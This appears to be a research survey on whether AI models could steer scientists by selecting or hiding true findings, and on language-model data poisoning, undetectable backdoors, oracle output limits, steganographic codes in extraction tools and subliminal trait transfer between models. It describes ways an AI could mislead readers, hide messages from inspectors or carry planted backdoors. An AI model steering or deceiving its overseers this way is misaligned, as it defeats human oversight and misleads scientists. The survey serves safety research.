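It would be higher for a learner with rich data about people. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, give some idea of how much higher. They had language models propose hypotheses based on recent preprints, and 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated the proposals. They also asked three AI models to predict the ratings. No correlation between predicted and actual ratings was above 0.35. In the example, a correlation of 0.35 would give a gain of 0.82.

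But a model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did much better. Given two hypotheses in biology, it picked the one the scientist had rated more likely to be true 67 percent of the time. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 with them. Ratings are only the first step toward consequences, and forecasting who will fund a finding or what a trial will show would be harder.

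Scientists' preferences were also fairly predictable. They favored ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A learner that had read an institute's earlier papers could use these preferences to guess which findings its scientists would pursue.

If everyone used the same extraction tool for years, later training data would describe the tool and how people had reacted to its results, so later learners could make better forecasts. Luck matters far more than steering in a single choice, but small gains from steering add up over many choices. If 100 institutes each choose from a different set of 64 findings, and r is 0.1 for each choice, the total gain averages 23 standard deviations, while luck typically moves the total by about 10.

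### Leaving findings out

If the institute can afford to pursue every marker it finds, the order in which it pursues them hardly matters, but the learner could still hide some markers. If it hides each one that it expects to set back its aim, the average gain is about 0.4 × r per marker. For 64 markers and r = 0.1, the total is 2.6 standard deviations, about eleven times the gain from choosing which marker comes first.

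To do this, the learner would have to hide about half of what it knows about the disease while still using it to predict diagnoses. The omission would also last only until someone else discovered the missing markers.

True but incomplete information can lead people astray even when nobody has selected it for that purpose. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) study what happens when people search where they already have some information. Their model can be illustrated with five laboratories choosing among five unexplored proteins. Each protein has a 10 percent chance of being worth 100, a 30 percent chance of being worth 40, and is otherwise worth nothing. Every laboratory picks a protein, sees everyone's results, and picks again. Several laboratories can profit from the same protein.

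With no information in advance, the laboratories spread out. Each earns an average of 22 in the first round. In the second, they all move to the best protein found, and each earns an average of about 61. There is a 41 percent chance that at least one protein turns out to be worth 100.

Then someone truthfully announces that one of the proteins is worth 40. A laboratory that tries another protein now gives up 18 on average, for an expected gain of 6 later. So every laboratory chooses the known protein twice and earns 80 instead of about 83, and none of them finds a protein worth 100.

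Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this with people playing a similar game. Revealing a middling option lowered the groups' earnings by 5 percent and their chance of finding the best option by 56 percent. Revealing a poor option made no significant difference, and revealing an excellent one helped. They found the same pattern in records of genetic research on 3,864 diseases. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 than for diseases where all the early candidates had looked poor. The effect was weaker where researchers competed more.

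Similarly, if a fairly good marker is easy to extract, researchers across a whole field could settle on it and miss a much better one. A learner pursuing a goal might cause this deliberately, but it would also happen if the fairly good marker were just the strongest pattern in the data.

Language models already leave things out unintentionally. Bao and colleagues found that all 26 models they tested proposed hypotheses of "no effect" less often than scientists did, probably because scientists seldom publish null results, so the models' training data contain few of them.

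### Limiting what comes out

Some oracle proposals try to reduce an AI's influence by restricting its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. People who want more varied answers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

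Several answers may be dangerous together even if each is safe alone. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Together, the two oracles could then produce a 10-bit message that nobody has judged safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. They also want each reward to depend on that answer alone, so that an oracle gains nothing by spreading a plan over several.

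A limit on answers also works for a sealed learner if people apply it to the extraction tool. If the blood model has a million weights of 32 bits each, its file holds 32 million bits, far too many for anyone to vet. A tool that can only name one of 64 proteins, though, passes on at most 6 bits, whatever the file contains. But like a probe, such a tool can't reveal anything people didn't think to list.

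The restriction on rewards adds little, because nobody rewards a sealed learner for its readers' reactions anyway. Combined answers are more dangerous here than with separate oracles, because all the findings come from one set of weights and need no further coordination to fit together. Checking each finding before extracting the next would expose a false finding but not a biased selection of true ones.

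Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider asking an oracle which research project on a list to fund. To judge its answer, they suggest funding its choice alongside a project picked at random from the list. The institute could do the same with markers, but at r = 0.1 it would need roughly 150 such pairs to distinguish steering from luck, and the scientists would have to know which side effect to measure. Choosing at random among equally good markers would be simpler, and ranking a marker first would then have no influence, but the draw couldn't include a marker that the learner had hidden.

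The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an even tighter restriction, in which an oracle answers only yes or no and people reset it after every answer. In *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, Häggström (2018) asks whether such an oracle could still smuggle out a dangerous message. He concludes that this may be possible in principle, but whether it would work in practice depends on whether the oracle could hide that its answers were dishonest.

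A frozen learner already resembles an oracle that people keep resetting, because it has no memory of earlier readings. But it has less to conceal, because it never has to give a wrong answer if it only selects among true findings. An oracle that encodes a message in yes-or-no answers will sometimes have to give a wrong one, which someone may notice.

### Whether people act on what machines find

Selection and omission can steer people only if they act on the findings. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Go, where records cover millions of moves by professional players. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and strong programs became widely available over the following year.

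Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, but rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Players also left familiar sequences of moves earlier. Before AlphaGo, the first original move in a game reduced a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did, and this difference later fell to about 0.1.

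The players did more than memorize. About 40 percent of their moves matched KataGo's choice, and when Shin and colleagues excluded these, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also showed it, and by then almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before.

A natural experiment supports the claim that AI caused the change, which the timing alone doesn't prove. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study of Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs. These players didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

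However, "quality" here is measured by KataGo's evaluations. KataGo misjudges certain rings of stones, so a player who picked up the same error from a program would not score any worse. The players, like the grandmasters whom Schut and colleagues taught, also learned mostly from the programs' moves and estimates rather than by reading weights.

Beheim found a smaller effect in 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Players' choice of the first two moves changed abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to normal, and no new family of openings appeared. Both results can be true if players kept their basic openings and improved the moves that followed.

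People are also more likely to adopt a machine's discovery if they can see that it works. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues had 1,155 people play a game in which the best strategy was to accept early losses for larger gains later. The participants played in groups of eight over five generations, with each generation learning from the one before. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were machines.

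Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 mixed groups, it survived through every later generation, after the machines had gone. Players chose whom to learn from by their scores, without being told which players were machines, and 90 percent of the second generation chose a machine. In a simulation where players copied someone at random, the machines made no lasting difference.

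Disease markers have no such score. Scientists have to decide which ones to pursue before any trial has shown how useful they are, so a tool's ranking may influence their choice more than it would in a game.

In ordinary research, advice from AI has had a modest effect. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly chose about half of 31,020 preprints in 2024 and emailed their authors AI-written feedback. The emails led to 12.55 percent more revisions within a month, but revisions were so rare that this was only one extra revision for every 200 papers. Some authors may have revised simply because they got an email, since the control group received none.

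AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has had clearer effects on what scientists study. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, estimate that laboratories submitted 41 percent more experimental structures to the public archive where the program's predictions were usable for a whole protein. Submissions for proteins already in the archive rose by 64 percent, but submissions for proteins new to the archive did not rise. The program drew experiments toward what was already well known, and those experiments will help train its successors.

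Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found a shift in the other direction. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold2 rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. Hill and Stein counted papers on topics such as protein function, while Mohnen and Gans counted experimental structures, so a prediction may encourage biologists to study a protein while giving laboratories less reason to determine its structure. Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research.

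### Adoption without steering

AlphaGo changed how people play Go, but its training rewarded winning its own games, not how people would play afterward. AlphaFold2's training rewarded accurate predictions of protein structures. Both systems had a plain causal effect, and AlphaFold2's effect also had a consistent direction where it drew experiments toward familiar proteins.

Other AI tools seem to narrow research in a similar way. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that, among 41.3 million papers, those that used AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than the others, concentrated where data are plentiful. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas with AI agents and found them more tightly clustered than human papers in the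 same fields. Neither result suggests that the tools favored these topics because of what scientists would do next.

Studies of adoption help estimate how much a learner could achieve by steering people. If scientists pursue the top-ranked marker only half the time and otherwise choose at random, the gain at r = 0.1 falls from 0.23 to 0.12. But to find out whether a learner is steering anyone, researchers would have to vary the consequences of its findings and see whether the findings changed.

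An experiment with an adviser that researchers know is hostile could at least show how vulnerable people are. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) propose training some chess programs to help a player and others to make the player lose through deceptively bad advice. The player wouldn't know which kind was giving the advice. To test selection among true findings, researchers could restrict the hostile program to recommending sound moves, then measure how many more games its players lost than players who received sound moves chosen at random.

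## What data poisoning shows about planting false knowledge

Researchers can also study hostile influence by poisoning a model's training data themselves. In data poisoning, someone adds material to the training data so that the model learns something false or hidden. This tests one part of the path from data to decision, in which an attacker changes what the model learns and users later receive it.

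A poisoned learner can steer people toward an outsider's aim without wanting anything itself, just as a thermometer that reads too high can benefit a manufacturer that also sells fever medicine.

Some attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Others plant a false claim that the model repeats to anyone who asks.

### How much poison an attacker needs

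Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

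The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the models with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

In ordinary statistics, by contrast, a fixed number of false records has less effect as the dataset grows. Suppose the institute has 10,000 donors, 1,000 of whom fell ill, and a protein unrelated to the disease is high in a tenth of those who fell ill and a tenth of those who didn't. Someone alters the records of 50 donors who fell ill to show high levels. People with high levels now seem to have a 14.3 percent risk and everyone else 9.5 percent, so the protein looks like a marker. With ten times as many donors, the same 50 changes would give 10.4 percent and 9.9 percent, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

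A trigger phrase probably escapes this dilution because it appears only in the poisoned documents. Clean documents don't show what should follow it, so adding more of them does little to counteract the poison. But further training on clean text did slowly weaken another backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, which made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors survive the additional training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

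A false fact might mislead the institute's scientists where gibberish after a strange phrase wouldn't, but it usually has to compete with the true one. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models with 500 million to 7 billion weights on statements about well-known facts, some of them altered. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time when a tenth of the statements were false, 27 to 33 percent when half were false, and more than 55 percent when nine-tenths or more were false.

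So the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to facts that the rest of the data contradicts, but it may be more accurate for obscure facts. If only a dozen papers mention a certain protein, 20 false articles would be most of what a learner reads about it. Unfortunately, people mainly want to extract knowledge from a learner about subjects where little is known.

### False claims that pass ordinary tests

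The best-known medical experiment is Alber and colleagues' *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They added AI-written misinformation to The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments) with false claims about vaccines took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8 percent.

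This is a small effect from a tiny amount of poison, and the team found it by reading hundreds of passages the models had written. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. TechSpot reported that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the false articles hadn't targeted.

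Alber and colleagues built a screen that breaks a passage into simple claims, such as that a drug treats a disease, and looks for each one in a database of 416,302 relationships drawn from the medical literature. It caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages. But a newly discovered disease marker wouldn't be in the database either, so the screen would be nearly useless for judging a discovery, though it suits a chatbot that ought to repeat accepted medicine.

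Even a model's answers to direct questions about a planted fact can mislead us about how it uses that fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each fact. On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time.

Tian and Rizoiu then used the same models in a guessing game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. It picked the false capital in only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

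The reverse also happened in a version with half as much poison. The smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 games, and for 26 of those games it still got the fact right when asked directly. A tool that reported only a model's direct answers would therefore miss some of the damage and exaggerate the rest.

The same study includes a real case from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police said they had taken legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Of 36 answers about the fires from models trained on those posts, 15 asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on corrected posts. Some of the models trained on the false posts reproduced the story without the inflated number, so a check for the number alone would have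 missed them.

### Looking inside poisoned models

Most poisoning studies measure a model's answers, which a quarantined learner doesn't give. A few also examine the network.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in a language model with 70 billion weights. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as established. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then used a probe they had trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations. For most claims, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. The exceptions were the most absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

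As far as anyone could tell, the network now represented the false claim much as it represented real knowledge, and the probe's reading was accurate. In the institute's terms this is a learner error, like the one from the broken freezer, except that someone caused this one deliberately.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a harder test. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, then looked for a single direction in its activations that separated false claims from true ones, including claims not used in the search. This exposed most of the planted falsehoods. It missed three of the five false claims about plausible events from before the model's original training data ended, and all of the false claims about later events, which nothing in that data contradicted.

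The institute couldn't easily copy this test, because the search learned from other falsehoods that the researchers had planted themselves. Some of its success may also have come from the style of the invented documents. They contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe detected this difference.

Churina and colleagues found that the damage in their models was concentrated in the last layers. Copying activations from a clean version of a model into the poisoned version reversed up to 56.8 percent of the flipped preferences. This result is encouraging, but the method requires a clean version, and these models had learned the right answers before being poisoned. A learner trained on poisoned data from the start might contain no right answer to recover.

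Backdoors pose a different problem for inspection because the network behaves normally until it receives the trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares types of sparse autoencoder for finding backdoors without knowing the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes comparing which features activate with and without a trigger, in a poisoned model and a clean one. This comparison can help researchers understand a known backdoor, but not discover an unknown one.

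An attacker could also tamper with the extraction tool. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered only the half of a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds activations from features. When they ran three language models with the altered autoencoder in place, the models added an unrequested line to the programs they wrote, even though their own weights were unchanged. Several standard measures of the autoencoder's quality changed relatively little.

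The half that finds features stayed the same, so scientists who only read a list of features would see no difference. They would be vulnerable if they tested a feature by changing its strength and watching the model's prediction, because that test runs through the altered half. An institute that downloads its autoencoder from a stranger gives attackers a second way to plant false knowledge, however carefully it chose its blood samples.

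### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Inspection also has mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any loan approved by changing a few digits of the application, and the bank can't find out. The attacker here runs the training, which is a much stronger position than posting false articles online.

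Their first method can plant a backdoor in any classifier and hide it from an inspector who can only submit inputs and see outputs. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that a program can check without the key. The model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. To find even one input on which it differs from the original model, the inspector would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof does not rule out detection by someone who reads the weights, as users of a microscope would.

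The second result does cover that case. The inspector gets all the weights and the training data and still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple types of model, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Both use random numbers to process the input before the learned part begins. A dishonest trainer can choose numbers that look random but conceal a pattern, and finding the pattern would require solving a problem that researchers believe no efficient program can solve.

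*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) brings this closer to modern networks. The attacker edits the final layers of a trained classifier and covers the edits with random noise. The guarantee is that nobody can efficiently distinguish the result from a clean model with the same kind of noise added, though they might still be able to distinguish it from a model straight from training.

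*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in the opposite direction for an outsider who can only poison data. It considers attackers whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn the rule from 1,000 labeled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker can't get it into the model.

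| Result | Attacker | Models covered | Inspector has | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Runs the training | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Can't find an input where the backdoor acts |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, hidden randomness | Runs the training | Two simple types with random features | All weights and training data | Can't tell whether a backdoor exists |
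| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Edits finished weights | Trained classifiers with several final layers | All weights | Can't tell it from a clean model with added noise |
| Kaneko | Controls only labels in the data | Any model from an efficient training procedure | All weights and labeled examples of triggers | Can reconstruct the trigger rule |

Kaneko's defender needs examples of triggers, which usually turn up only after someone has used the backdoor or found it by testing. The result is about working out the rule from those examples, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an unused backdoor.

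The hidden-randomness result is less alarming for people who read a network instead of running it, because a backdoor this well hidden can't change what their extraction tool tends to report, unless the attacker has also slipped the key into the tool or into the donors' measurements. Suppose the tool reported a certain false marker for 90 percent of backdoored networks but only 10 percent of clean ones. Running it would then be an efficient way to detect the backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient way exists.

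So anything in a network that systematically misleads its readers must leave a detectable difference. But the scientists might still miss it, because the institute has only one blood model, with no clean copy to compare it with, and the false marker would look to them like a discovery.

### Sealing the learner comes too late

Quarantine restricts what a learner can do, but a data poisoner finishes their work before the learner exists. If the training text comes from the open web, anyone who can post there can try to add to it.

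Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on somebody else's web page would reach a language model. They looked at 181,857 pages from a public archive that many developers use. Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of them. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material:

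0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13 percent is small, but it is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection (0.067 percent). At 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They didn't post anything on real sites, so defenses against automated comments might lower the rate, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

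The researchers also trained models on text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1 percent of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favored company 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a model trained without it. Training both models on clean data to act as assistants shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to less than 3.

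Nobody has a reason to train a quarantined learner as an assistant, so it would not get whatever protection that training gives a chatbot. The scientists would be reading the network at the stage where Graf and colleagues found the poison strongest.

The blood model is much better protected, because the public can't write in its records. An attacker would need access to the samples, the measuring equipment or the hospitals' diagnoses. Some risk remains, because a company that sells a test for some protein might have a motive to tamper with the data and access through a contract with the laboratory.

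A learner that trains on medical literature falls between the two. Alber and colleagues sorted the parts of The Pile by how easily outsiders could add misinformation. Most of its medical content came from the better-guarded parts, such as the PubMed archive, but a significant share came from ordinary web pages. Training only on the better-guarded parts would exclude anonymous comments, but fraudulent papers could still get in through journals. Bengio and colleagues' safety bound for Scientist AI assumes that nobody has chosen the data in order to cause harm.

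### An outsider's aim and a learner's own

These experiments leave open whether a learner could plant false knowledge in itself. Such a learner would have to develop everything the attacker already has, including an aim and a way to write into the weights. An attacker can easily write into the weights by adding documents that state the falsehood to the training data. Gradient descent then stores the falsehood because that helps the model predict those documents.

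An attacker who poisons a model adds documents to its training data, and training then teaches the model the false knowledge in them. A learner has no documents to add, and one with its own aim would have to work against the training procedure.

However, Slocum and colleagues' results make it hard to rely on inspecting a network to distinguish deliberately planted knowledge from honest knowledge when the planted claims are plausible and about new subjects. If a learner ever managed to store a falsehood to mislead its readers, the tools tested so far might not detect it.

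Some traits may pass between models through data that seem unrelated to them, but a false marker could spread through ordinary publication. If the institute announces protein Y as a marker and other laboratories write about it before testing it, the medical literature used to train the next model could easily include 250 documents that mention Y as a marker, none of them written by an attacker.

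## Hidden messages in representations and extracted data

Other laboratories can test a published false marker because they can see it. Extracted material could also carry something that its readers don't notice but another model picks up. Steganography means hiding a message in ordinary-looking content so that only a prepared receiver finds it.

In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984), Simmons imagined two prisoners planning an escape. The warden lets them write to each other only if he can read every letter. They may attach an authentication code, a string of bits that lets the receiver check that the warden hasn't forged the letter. Simmons showed that they could hide the plan in the code.

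Each hidden bit weakens the authentication by one bit, as Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If the prisoners use 8 bits of a 20-bit code for the plan, the visible letter stays the same, but the warden's chance of passing off a forgery rises from about 1 in a million to 1 in 4,096.

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how well a message is hidden. The measure is the relative entropy between ordinary content and content that carries a message:

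D = sum of P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x)), over every possible text x

P(x) is how often a text turns up in ordinary content, and Q(x) is how often it turns up in content that hides a message. If D is zero, P and Q are identical, and no inspector can tell whether a text hides a message. The closer D is to zero, the more secure the message.

Suppose the institute's extraction tool prints scores for 100 proteins, and the last digit of an ordinary score is even half the time. A hidden message makes it even 60 percent of the time. Each digit then contributes

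0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits

which makes 2.9 bits for the whole list. An inspector who never raises a false alarm will miss the message with a probability of at least 2^−D, or 13 percent. If the digits are even only 51 percent of the time, D for the whole list is about 0.03 bits and the inspector will miss the message at least 98 percent of the time. A sender who first scrambles the message with a random key can bring D down to zero, but then the receiver needs the key.

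The inspector also has to know what ordinary content looks like. That is easy for last digits, but nobody knows how an ordinary learner would rank the proteins.

### Why a message needs a receiver

The prisoners must agree on a code before they can use it. A scientist reading a list of markers has no such code, so even if the last digits of the scores spelled out a plan in binary, the scientist would see only scores. Which protein comes first could still influence the scientist, but through the list's plain meaning rather than a hidden message.

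Another model might be able to receive a message. If the institute trains a model on the extracted lists, gradient descent will fit any pattern that lowers the loss, including patterns too faint for a person to notice. But the model can fit a pattern without decoding it. A model trained on lists with too many even digits would normally just learn to print too many even digits. It could learn something else from them only if its weights linked even digits to something else.

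Language models can hide short messages when told to, but a sealed learner receives no such instructions. Training together or starting from the same weights can also give networks a shared code that nobody intended.

### The map that hid a photograph

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained two networks together on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and the other, G, turns a map into a photograph. Training rewarded them for producing realistic images and penalized any difference between an original and its copy after a round trip:

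loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. An ordinary map can't satisfy this, because it doesn't record the color of every roof or the position of every tree. Yet the copied photographs were nearly identical to the originals. One original showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed that area as solid gray, but G reproduced the dots.

F had stored the missing details in the map as faint variations in brightness, which Chu and colleagues made visible by increasing the contrast. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map, too little for a person to see, damaged the copied photograph nearly as badly as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the copy. Smoother noise did little harm, so most of the information was in the fine variations rather than in the visible map.

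Both networks had adapted to this code. As training continued, the researchers could make G produce a photograph of their choosing with smaller and smaller changes to a map. The code could develop without either network having an aim, because the loss penalized failing to recover the photograph's details and the map could carry them only in the code.

### The same kind of loss in an extraction tool

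Natural language autoencoders have a similar loss, with a description in place of the map. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second rebuilds the activation from that description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that this objective does not require the description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

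In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries. They then looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If the second model had relied on a code in the wording, these changes should have made its reconstructions much worse. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, and the difference didn't grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences worsened the reconstructions more, but it also removed some of the content.

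Wartime postal censors rephrased telegrams for the same reason. In one story, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still expect that enough training would produce a code. A description containing such a code would look better than it is, because the second model would rebuild the activation accurately using information that isn't in the plain meaning of the words. The scientists might then take that accuracy as support for what the words say.

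Longer training can also make descriptions less useful, even without a hidden code. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions kept improving after the first 100 rounds of training, while the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or how a model had solved a math problem. They note that copying the text the model was reading would also satisfy the objective. Developers could discourage codes by having an unrelated model paraphrase every description before the second model sees it, both during and after training.

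### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pass on a preference through lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning and published a later version of the study in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with other models and settings.

Researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then trained another copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about the animal. Finally, they asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

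The model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before it was trained on numbers from a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves. Afterward, it did so in up to 50.4 percent when training and testing both used its default opening instruction, and the figure reached 97.9 percent when both used an instruction that called the model ChatGPT. The same method can pass on worse traits. Hughes (2026) reported in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models picked up violent tendencies from other models' data, although the data never referred to violence.

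Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same weights, but not when they started from different random weights. They also proved a theorem about why the shared start matters. Suppose the teacher takes one small gradient step toward a trait, which also slightly changes its answers to unrelated questions. The student then takes one small step toward imitating one of those answers. To a first approximation, this step can't move the student away from the trait and usually moves it closer.

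A network with only two weights is enough to see why. Say its answer to a question about numbers rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second. Training on the trait changes the teacher's weights by (0.1, 0.2), so its answer shifts by 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the student's loss is half the squared gap between the two answers, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 changes its weights by 0.1 × 0.5 × (3, 1), or (0.15, 0.05). We can check whether the student moved in the teacher's direction by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results:

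0.15 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.025

A positive total means that the student moved partly in the teacher's direction. The total always equals the step size times the square of the shift in the answer, here 0.1 × 0.5², so it cannot be negative. The teacher had moved in the direction that reduces the error on the trait fastest, so a student that moves even partly in that direction also reduces the error.

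The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because most of the gap between the two answers is then unrelated to the trait, and the same change in a weight can have a different effect in each network.

The theorem covers only a single training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training in a small network that reads handwritten digits, using a design by Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits with the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

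The student never trained on a picture of a digit, but it recognized 55 percent of them on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the spare outputs and the digit outputs are connected only through the earlier layers they share. Each update had a tiny effect on digit recognition. The direction that matched the spare outputs and the direction that improved digit recognition agreed by an average of 0.0075, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Kitkana and Arora removed this overlap from every update, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student still matched the spare outputs just as well.

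The digit network is more like the blood model than the wolf-loving chatbot is, because neither the digit network nor the blood model contains language. If the institute trained a second network to imitate the blood model's outputs, starting from the same initial weights as the blood model, the second network could pick up more from the blood model than those outputs seem to contain.

### When transmission fails

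Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Transmission was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the test. The student mentioned wolves 50.4 percent of the time when the test opened with the instruction used in training, but only 12.9 percent of the time without it.

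However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) both report transmission when training updates all the weights, so the add-on can't be the whole explanation.

Some traits don't pass from teacher to student at all. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal acts mostly by adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly never made the model name the animal as its favorite, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers the teacher generated either.

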